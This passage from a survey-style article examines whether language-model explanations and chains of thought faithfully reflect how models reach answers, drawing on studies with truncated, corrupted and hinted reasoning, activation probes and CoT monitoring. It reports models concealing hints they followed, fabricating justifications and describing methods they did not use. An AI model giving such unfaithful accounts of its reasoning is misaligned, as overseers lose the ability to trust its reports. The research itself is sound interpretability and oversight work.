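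Camburu and colleagues then built an explanation-first system, which chooses the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.71%, but 64.27% of the explanations were now correct. They suggest that when this system gives the right label, it is more likely to do so for the right reasons.

The label here depends only on the explanation, but the form of an explanation often reveals the label. A typical explanation for a neutral pair has the form "Just because X, doesn't mean Y". A separate network given only the human explanations predicted 96.83% of the labels correctly. The part of the model that generates explanations could therefore infer "neutral" from a telltale word in the hypothesis and then produce the usual phrase for neutral pairs.

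Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, found that this system could contradict itself. Their method had four steps:

1. Turn one of the system's explanations into a contradictory statement, for example by removing "not".
2. Use a model that works in reverse to write a new hypothesis that might lead to that statement.
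3. Give the system the original premise and the new hypothesis.
4. Check whether its explanation is one of the contradictory statements.

One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the system predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

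Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 540 different pairs of contradictory explanations. A check of 100 pairs suggested that the new hypothesis was realistic in about 82% of all pairs, which leaves roughly 443, or one for every 22 test items. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed, so contradictions may be rare on ordinary inputs.

Contradictory explanations can still be faithful. As Camburu and colleagues point out, a model might detect a dog in a picture when answering one question, miss it when answering another, and accurately report what it detected each time. In the snowboarding example, the explanation did produce the label, because the part of the system that chose the label received only the explanation. The fault was in how the system wrote the explanation. Making an answer depend on an explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation is a sensible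 response to the input.

### Supporting sentences beside the answer

Many HotpotQA models had one part that selected the answer and another that marked the supporting sentences. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) examined two such models in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*. Both were trained on the sum of the losses for the two parts. The models sometimes took answers from sentences they had not marked, and sometimes marked sentences that had nothing to do with the answer.

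In one of these models, 11.55% of the answers were outside the marked sentences. The usual scores don't reflect this problem because they grade the answer and the evidence separately. A model can get full marks for its answer and half marks for its evidence even if it leaves out the sentence that contains the answer. When Schuff and colleagues passed only the marked sentences to the part of the model that selects the answer, the share fell to 1.53%.

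They also deleted sentences and checked whether the original model's answer changed. Deleting up to four marked sentences changed 77.06% of the answers, and deleting up to four unmarked ones changed 16.39%. The first figure is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because the model has to select its answer from the text, so deleting the sentence with the answer forces a change whether or not the model used that sentence as evidence. The second figure is more informative, because it suggests that about a sixth of the answers relied on something the model hadn't marked.

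### Explanations that give the answer away

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built each of the three arrangements from T5 to compare them on the same tasks. They also tested a fourth design, which writes an explanation for every possible answer and then chooses an answer.

Hase and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps an observer, another T5 model, predict the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. An explanation such as "The answer is Henrik Dahl" would make prediction easy without giving any reason, so they separated explanations that leak the answer from those that don't. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85% of the human explanations for the commonsense questions leak, as do about 97% of those in e-SNLI.

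For each item $i$, let $d_i$ be 1 if adding the explanation turns the observer's wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. The score averages $d_i$ within each group, and then gives the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{not leaking}} d_i + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\text{leaking}} d_i\right),$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the groups. Suppose 90 explanations out of 100 leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 30 points. The plain average is a gain of 15 points, but the adjusted score is −5.

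The results, in percentage points, were:

| Arrangement | SNLI | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| Answer first | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Explanation first | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| An explanation for every possible answer | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Human explanations | 4.3 | 14.7 |

The model with separate outputs did worst on both datasets. Its explanations misled the observer about its answers, especially when they didn't leak the answer, as one would expect if the model had learned the two outputs independently. The problem is hard to see without the adjustment, because the observer still predicted 93.7% of the model's SNLI answers correctly. The answer-first model's scores are hard to distinguish from zero, since their uncertainty is about 4 points either way.

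A high score doesn't show that the explanation influenced the answer, because a model that answers first can't use its explanation to choose an answer but can still write one that helps an observer work out which answer it chose. None of the four designs had a statistically significant effect on task accuracy, which suggests the models gained little from learning the explanations.

Human ratings were not a good substitute for this test. Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations on a five-point scale, and the ratings didn't correlate well with the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

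Kunz and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared two versions of GPT-2 on the commonsense questions. Human raters judged that 28.5% of one version's explanations gave valid reasoning, compared with 10.7% of the other's. But after further training on the explanations, BERT answered about equally well with either set, at 46.0% and 46.8%.

### Answers and explanations that fail together

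Wiegreffe and colleagues thought a large model might learn to answer and to explain equally well without sharing information between the two tasks. They used two tests to look for signs of shared information in a T5 model that wrote its answer before its explanation.

The first test added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the answer and the explanation share information, the same amount of noise should disrupt both. When asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" and gave a reasonable explanation with a noise variance of up to 15. At 20, it produced neither a valid answer nor a valid explanation. Over the whole dataset, accuracy fell most between 15 and 20, and the explanations were worst at 20. Answers and explanations also deteriorated together on the other two datasets.

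In the second test, Wiegreffe and colleagues estimated how sensitive the answer and the explanation were to each input word, hid the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of words, and retrained the model. Hiding the words that mattered for the answer harmed the explanations more than hiding random words did, and hiding the words that mattered for the explanation likewise harmed the answers more. The two outputs therefore relied on some of the same words.

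These results show that the answer and the explanation are associated, but not that one depends on the other. The museum model with two unconnected rules could pass both tests. Enough noise would make the passage unreadable, so both rules would fail. Both outputs rely on the words "Henrik Dahl", so hiding them would harm both. Only editing one output while keeping the input fixed would show whether the other depends on it.

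Because this T5 model answers first, such an edit could show only that its explanation depends on its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanations. If a model fails them, its answers and explanations are unlikely to be closely linked, but a model that passes may still have reached its answer in a way its explanation doesn't mention.

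### Whether learning to explain discourages shortcuts

Even if a model never uses its written explanation to reach its answer, training on explanations might improve the answer. The two outputs share most of the model's parameters, so learning people's reasons could make the model more likely to use those reasons when it answers. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, using six models with 140 million to 774 million parameters. They compared models trained only to answer with models also trained to write a human-style explanation after each answer.

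They identified words that tend to go with a particular label, such as "sleeping" with contradiction, and collected anti-shortcut examples, in which those words point to the wrong label. If learning the explanations weakened the shortcuts, accuracy on these examples should rise.

On SNLI, training with explanations often improved scores on the anti-shortcut items when there was little training data, but tended to lower them when there was more. A medium-sized GPT-2 gained 3.6 points on these items after training on 1,000 examples with explanations, but lost 1.4 points with 50,000. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones of the same family. The results for commonsense questions were more mixed.

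The effect of the explanations depended on their content. With 1,000 training examples, correct explanations raised the accuracy of BART-large (2019), a 400-million-parameter model, on the SNLI anti-shortcut items by 2.0 points, and explanations assigned to the wrong examples lowered it by 2.5 points. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five runs. On the commonsense questions, explanations of why the right answer is right raised the model's overall accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options are wrong lowered it by 4.1 points.

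Learning to explain can affect how a model answers, even when the answer comes first. But it doesn't reliably stop the model from using shortcuts, and with plenty of data it can make the model rely on them more. This fits the loss, which rewards the model for imitating human reasons but not for using them to reach its answer. Ross and colleagues tested only explanations that followed the answer, so their results don't show what happens when the explanation comes first.

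### Four causal structures

The order of the outputs limits what can influence what, but a model may not use every influence that the order allows. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes the possibilities for a language model with a chain of thought. It treats the question as fixed and considers how the instruction, which includes the task description and any worked examples, affects the reasoning and the answer:

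| Structure | What influences the answer |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | The chain of thought, with the instruction acting only through it |
| Common cause | The instruction, which also influences the chain of thought |
| Full connection | Both the instruction and the chain of thought |
| Isolation | Neither |

On this account, the causal chain is ideal because the written reasoning fully determines the answer to a given question. In the common-cause structure, the reasoning and the answer may agree, but neither influences the other. The museum model with two unconnected rules has a common-cause structure, with the passage and question as the common cause.

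A language model's design permits full connection, because each new word can depend on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. The model's behavior can still fit any of the four structures. Training on text may teach it to imitate step-by-step reasoning without teaching it to base its answer on the steps.

*CausalFlip* (2026) goes further and describes chain of thought as essentially correlational instead of causal. It notes that a language model gives reasoning steps $s$ and an answer $y$, together the sequence $z=[s;y]$, the probability

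$$p_\theta(z\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|z|}p_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t}),$$

where $z_{<t}$ is everything written before word $t$. On this view, each step rests on statistical association, so the model can follow misleading patterns in the wording instead of the real causal relations in the problem.

The formula describes any model that writes one word at a time, including one that reasons perfectly, so it doesn't establish that much. Such a model also computes each word from the earlier ones, so changing the earlier words can change the answer. Whether the answer does change depends on what the model has learned, and experimenters can test this by editing the reasoning.

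*Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the same structures to GPT-4 (2023) and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025), using significance tests to infer the most likely structure for each task. These tests can miss a real but small effect when the sample is limited, so a full connection in which the reasoning only weakly influences the answer could look like a common cause.

The study treats a common cause as a sign that the model leans towards an answer before writing, then justifies it with the chain of thought. The museum model has the same structure for a different reason. Its explanation output copies a sentence without using the answer, so it isn't justifying that answer.

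### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the same study as the Dallas test, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) adds 36 and 59. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model used internal features that work like entries in a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, as well as features that calculate the sum. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which adds the digits column by column and carries the one.

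Barez and colleagues call such explanations incomplete because they leave out a shortcut the model used, and consider them "lossy, not false". That may be too generous here, because if no internal step carried a one, the explanation is false as well as incomplete.

The mismatch probably arises because the model learned the two skills from different kinds of text. It could learn to add from examples of sums, where any method that gives the right digits works, and to describe addition from people's accounts of the schoolbook method. Neither kind of text contains information about the model's own internal calculation.

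## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku described its method of addition only after it had given the sum, so the description could not have affected the answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning before its answer. When Wei and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, it raised the hope that models would use the written steps to reach their answers, and that anyone could read the steps to see how. Many researchers claimed that such text made models easier to interpret, but Lanham and colleagues objected that this holds only if the text is faithful to the model's actual reasoning. In 2023 they tested its faithfulness by changing the text and checking whether the answer changed too.

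### Four changes to a chain of thought

They used a model with 175 billion parameters, trained to act as a helpful assistant, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences, and changed them in four ways:

1. They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
2. They had a second model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake. The original model continued the reasoning from there and then answered.
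3. They had a model reword the opening of the chain without seeing the question. The original model again finished the reasoning and answered.
4. They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots.

Cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it tests whether the answer was fixed before the model finished writing. Rewording it tests whether the answer depends on a signal in the phrasing that a reader would miss. Replacing it with dots tests whether the model benefits only from extra computation, since a language model does some computing for every token it processes, even a meaningless one.

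In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to work out what share of the whole population has at least four, which is 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20% in the middle of the written reasoning, the original model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the written step.

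Lanham and colleagues gave each question set one score for the cuts and one for the mistakes. Let $s(t)$ be the share of answers that stay the same when a fraction $t$ of the chain comes before the cut or the mistake. The score is

$$\int_0^1 \big(1-s(t)\big)\,dt,$$

which is 0 if the change never affects the answer and 1 if it always does.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes |
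|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic from a civil-service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
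| School science, harder set (ARC Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| School science, easier set (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The same model's answers therefore depended much more on its written reasoning for some questions than for others. Removing the whole chain changed more than 60% of the answers to the algebra problems, but fewer than 10% of those on each of the three science sets.

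Answers can also depend on reasoning that doesn't improve them. The logic questions had the second-highest dependence scores, although the written reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. It must have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. On HellaSwag, the reasoning made the model less accurate.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret in the test that inserted mistakes into the reasoning than in the test that cut the reasoning. Up to a fifth of the inserted sentences may not have contained a plausible mistake. The model also wrote the rest of the reasoning after the inserted sentence, so it could correct a mistake in the next sentence and return to its original answer while still relying on the text.

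Rewording the chain left accuracy nearly unchanged, and rows of dots brought no improvement over having no chain. So neither hidden signals in the phrasing nor extra computation explained why chains helped this model. The result for dots may not hold for every model, because Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which filler text helped models solve problems they had failed, particularly after suitable training.

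### Larger models and easier questions

Lanham and colleagues also compared how often the chain changed the answer in models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, it did so more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 175 billion. They also tested addition problems, controlling the difficulty by changing how many numbers had to be added and how many digits each had. The chain again changed the answer less often for larger models, and it also did so less often for easier problems.

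They found that the larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning. They describe this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning, although they themselves distinguish dependence on the text from faithfulness. The trend doesn't extend to the smallest models, because those with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from writing a chain of thought.

It is not always desirable for the answer to depend on the written reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, consider a model that can answer a simple question immediately but finds a mistake in its reasoning. It would probably do better to give its immediate answer than the one that follows from the mistake. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, calls the idea that a question affects the answer only through the chain of thought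 "naive".

### Answers that show in the activations first

The chains in Lanham and colleagues' tests were short. A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences, which leaves more room for text that has no effect on the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, had an answer before their text revealed it. They used three methods at many points in each chain. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, predicted the final answer. The researchers also made the model answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues did when they cut chains short. Finally, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

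On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the chain, while the reader could identify the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call these chains "performative", because the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

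For example, one MMLU question asks what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. Another question asks for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's prediction changed when the model's text reached the difference between the versions.

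Boppana and colleagues compared the two sets of questions by measuring how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the chain, then averaging the difference between the two rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions GPT-OSS's text matched its activations less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did.

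This kind of gap doesn't prove that the written reasoning is a pretence. A person who is fairly sure of an answer but checks the alternatives before writing it down would produce the same gap, because someone reading the notes couldn't name the answer until the end. On MMLU, though, the checking seldom changed the outcome. When Boppana and colleagues took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, they kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

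They also looked at turns in the reasoning, such as going back on an earlier step or suddenly noticing something. They write in the abstract that these turns appear almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but their counts for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU show a smaller difference. Responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout had 2.0 turns per 100 steps, and the others had 4.5. Turns are therefore a weak sign of real uncertainty. Neither the probe's shifts nor the written turns consistently came first.

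Model size had an effect in the same direction as in 2023. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU test on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the probe was less accurate at the start of their chains of reasoning. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's initial accuracy was near chance.

### Having an answer early and using it

A probe can find an answer in a model's activations even if the model makes no use of it. To test for use, Cox and colleagues changed the activations. They studied five language models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. At the last token before the chain, they averaged the activations over the questions that a model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

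$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

Cox and colleagues could predict a model's final answer well from how far its activations on a new question pointed in the direction of $w$. They report how often the method ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so chance is 0.5. For questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism, the figure was at least 0.988 for every model. For logical deduction, where the chains generally helped most, it was between 0.688 and 0.878, so the models evidently worked out more of those answers while writing.

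Next, at every token $t$ after the prompt, they added a multiple of $w$ to the activations $x_t$:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers always pushed the model away from an answer it had got right. They compared $w$ with random directions of the same length at right angles to it, because a changed answer is weak evidence by itself. Any large disturbance can ruin a model's reasoning, and a model that guesses between two options will change its answer half the time. For every model and every task, pushing along $w$ changed more answers than pushing along the random directions did. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which the random pushes disturbed least.

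The models' written reasoning under this pressure took two main forms. Sometimes a model invented a fact to fit the new answer. One model, pushed towards "yes" on whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In these cases, the push changed the reasoning as well as the answer. Other times, a model stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, so the push must have affected the answer by a route outside the written reasoning.

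These experiments show that the direction of the early answer can influence the final one. They don't show how much it does in ordinary use, because the push continued while the model wrote its chain and its answer. The push may also have changed more than the answer, such as what the model treats as fact about Messi. When Cox and colleagues repeated the test on a reasoning model, neither $w$ nor the random directions changed many answers. This result gives little reason to think that an early answer controls the outcome in reasoning models, though they present it as corroboration.

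Cox and colleagues also compared removing a chain with replacing it by a misleading one. Replacing the chain with dots changed at most 20% of the correct answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. But on the questions about anachronisms, where chains contributed least to accuracy, a chain supporting the wrong answer changed more than half of the answers for every model. So if an edit changes the answer, the answer depended on the edited text, but the original text may still have made no difference.

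### The sentence at which the answer settles

The most detailed study of where the dependence lies is by Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They tested three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B, on two sets of competition mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They cut each chain after every sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence $p_i$ in whatever answer it gave after sentence $i$. The sentence with the largest rise in confidence is the commitment boundary:

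$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

If the confidence after successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the fourth sentence. Real chains often looked like this. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one.

On average, gemma-4-26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the question set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The sentences after the boundary often contained hedging and rechecking, but confidence stayed high. Scalena and colleagues call this later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

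These figures cover only chains in which the reasoning as a whole made a difference. The study excluded every chain whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every chain that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. In the remaining chains, early steps mattered and the steps near the end mostly didn't. The study found no chains in which all the reasoning was unnecessary, but it had excluded most of the cases where that could have happened.

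The text before the boundary also seems to reflect real reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b often assigned some confidence to one or more other answers before reaching its final one. Chains of reasoning with these intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as those without them, and the same guesses tended to recur when the model attempted the same problem again.

To check the boundary in another way, Scalena and colleagues corrupted the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. They shifted a random selection of numbers by between 1 and 5, and asked for the answer again:

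| Numbers changed | Answer kept when the changes came before the boundary | Answer kept when the changes came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two columns aren't exactly comparable. For changes before the boundary, the model had to answer from only the corrupted opening of the chain. For changes after it, the model still had the intact opening, where it had already reached its answer. This could explain some of the difference, although the early numbers clearly mattered.

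The second column also complicates the claim that the late text has no effect. Changing half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still reading it. As with the questions about anachronisms, the model can do without this text but will sometimes follow it when it's wrong. This pattern would appear if the model used the late text to check its answer. Removing a check that found no error makes no difference, but the same check might have changed the answer if there had been an error to find. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the late text as useless, because it might help the model judge its confidence or deal with later questions, neither of which they measured.

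Stopping early reduced accuracy in tests with a probe trained to detect the boundary while the model was writing. On familiar kinds of mathematics problem, gpt-oss-20b used 39% fewer tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy when it stopped at the probe's first signal. When it waited for five signals in a row, it used 26% fewer tokens and kept 98% of its accuracy. Part of the loss occurred because the probe sometimes signalled too soon.

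Scalena and colleagues conclude that where the boundary falls depends more on the model than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a great deal. The findings may differ partly because Scalena and colleagues had removed the questions that a model can answer immediately, on which Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps.

### Which sentences a model can do without

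A model may not need every sentence of its reasoning, even those it writes before its answer settles. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of a chain of reasoning that still led to the right answer. They tested five open reasoning models on mathematics problems, and kept only those problems that a model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning.

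The researchers first deleted any sentence that gave the answer away by itself, and cut each chain of reasoning at the earliest point where the preceding text was enough to reach the answer. They then removed sentences one at a time, starting with those that had the least influence on later ones according to the model's internal signals. They kept a removal only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and could plausibly have written the remaining text. Between 18% and 31% of the sentences remained, depending on the model and the problem set.

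The other 70% or 80% of the sentences may still have contributed to the answer when they were there, even though the model can do without them. When Nikankin and colleagues removed sentences in random order, they were left with 22% to 33%, almost as few. If the order of removal hardly matters, many different selections of sentences must be enough, probably because the chains repeat themselves or because the model can fill in a missing step. Barez and colleagues point out that a model's internal computation may likewise have several routes to an answer, so that when an experimenter blocks one, the model uses another.

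Essential sentences were hard to identify from the text. Given the problem and the preceding reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell them from removable ones at most 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Probes on the models' activations were right at least 80% of the time. Unlike the probes, Gemini had not been trained on examples, but classifiers trained on the text alone also did worse than the probes.

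### Conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues argue from evidence like this that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They set out four conditions for a faithful chain. The chain for the museum question, which led from Lind's painting to the Vessel Museum and on to Henrik Dahl, could fail each condition:

| Condition | What it requires | How the museum chain could fail |
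|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | The model still answers "Dahl" after someone negates a step |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the reasoning, not from something else that it conceals | The model picks the first name in the passage, then writes a chain to justify it |
| Completeness | The chain includes every important influence on the answer | The model uses the steps and the first-name rule, but mentions only the steps |
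| Soundness | The steps meet the standards of good reasoning | The chain puts the painting in the wrong museum and still arrives at Dahl |

Their "causal dependence" requires more than the answer changing when someone edits the text. If a model copies a wrong total from its prompt into its last step, changing that step will change the answer, but the chain doesn't show that the copied total is the real reason for the answer. Tests that cut or corrupt the text mainly measure causal relevance and provide little evidence about whether a chain is complete.

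It is less clear whether soundness is required. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reason badly and that an accurate report of its reasoning would then be unsound, and they say that soundness is not a strict requirement. But they then call the four conditions jointly necessary. The first position better fits their definition of faithfulness, which concerns whether the chain matches the model's computation, not whether that computation was good.

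They also worry about how much researchers rely on these texts. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and had at least eight pages. GPT-4o read excerpts from each and sorted the papers by how they used the idea that a chain explains the model. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain accurately describing the model's computation, such as finding the cause of a model's errors by reading its reasoning. Another 15.2% presented the chain to readers as an explanation but based no method or safety argument on it.

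The overall figure changed little from an earlier version of the paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), which gave 24.4%. The figures for particular fields are less stable. The share for autonomous systems fell from 63% to 38% between the two versions, and the later figure for medicine, 40%, comes from only 35 papers. The count measures how far researchers depend on faithful chains, not how often the chains in those papers were unfaithful.

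Much of the evidence for this argument comes from chains that omit a hint given in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava object that an omission makes a chain incomplete, not unfaithful, because a model's computation runs along many paths at once and any account in sentences has to leave things out. Barez and colleagues partly agree, since they require a chain to include only the important causes, not every internal computation. The two groups disagree about which omissions matter. Leaving out one of several ways a model multiplied two numbers is less serious than leaving out that it copied the answer.

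### Tasks that need the written steps

Another reply, which Barez and colleagues attribute to Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), among others, is based on the difficulty of the task. If a model can solve a problem only after writing down intermediate results, the text must have carried some of the computation. The answer to such a problem has to depend on the written reasoning, and a reader has a chance of seeing how the model reached it. Scalena and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues both selected problems that the models couldn't solve directly and found text that mattered, which supports the claim that the answer depends on the reasoning.

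*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of a chain of thought more as a scratchpad a model uses for hard tasks than as a story about its reasoning. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took several steps to decode. METR counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if a model could decode it no more than 1% of the time without writing anything.

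Among 21,272 responses that used such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of decoding it. People checked only the responses that another language model, o3, had flagged, so they would have missed any case that o3 wrongly passed. The count also depends on a generous standard, because a chain that laid out the steps counted as faithful even if it gave a false account of where they came from. When METR counted a chain as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues.

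The written reasoning was informative even when it was incomplete. METR gave o3 the problem and the model's chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem itself. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that relied on a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well when the clues were so simple that the model could use them without writing about them. A chain of thought that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without deriving it probably looks suspicious whether or not it mentions a clue.

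This contradicts Barez and colleagues less than it may seem to. They accept that chains of thought are useful for monitoring, and that on hard tasks the text may be part of the computation. They want researchers to show that it is, task by task, before treating a chain as an explanation. Finding out whether a model cheated requires much less from the chain than finding out why it recommended a particular treatment.

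The argument from difficulty shows that the text must carry information but, as METR acknowledges, not that a person or a monitoring program will be able to understand it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) goes further, arguing that a monitor can fail even on tasks that require written reasoning. Whether a task requires it also depends on the model. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, the model with 13 billion parameters often changed its answer after reasoning where the one with 175 billion did not, so a problem that forces one model to write out its steps may not force its successor to.

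## Hints, rewards for right answers, and reasoning written to fit

METR's clues were a variant of the hint test, a common way to check whether a chain of thought leaves something out. The experimenter asks a question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the cue, the experimenter checks whether its reasoning mentions the cue. For the museum question, the cue might be "A curator thinks the answer is Marta Lind". A model fails the test if it switches to "Marta Lind" and writes that Lind founded the Vessel Museum, but doesn't mention the curator.

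Unlike tests that cut or corrupt the reasoning, the hint test asks whether the text mentions something else that affected the answer.

### Cues that models followed but did not mention

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the right option in every example question had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that the models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

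Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models, stating the answer plainly in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models came out in early 2025, so these figures may not hold for the models of late 2026.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the hint. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but a helpful one in less than 2%. A wrong hint gives the model something to discuss because it conflicts with the model's own working, whereas a correct hint may not have changed the answer, leaving no influence to report.

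A hint's absence from the written reasoning doesn't show how the model used it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku used a hint internally in one case. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation that presented 0.8 as the value of a cosine and ended at 4. Barez and colleagues explain that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

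### Whether silence about a hint means unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that an omission makes a chain incomplete and not unfaithful, first reproduced the usual result. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of cue:

- a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer
- a piece of metadata that contains the answer
- black squares that mark the right options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question

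When a model switched to the suggested answer, its reasoning left out the cue at least 80% of the time. It left out the metadata and the black squares nearly every time.

They then tested whether the models were leaving the cue out for brevity. If so, a model that answers the same question many times should mention the cue in some of its attempts. Suppose that $n$ attempts at a question end in the suggested answer and $c$ of them mention the cue. The probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

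$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With the professor's hint and 16 attempts, this came close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With the other cues, extra attempts made little difference.

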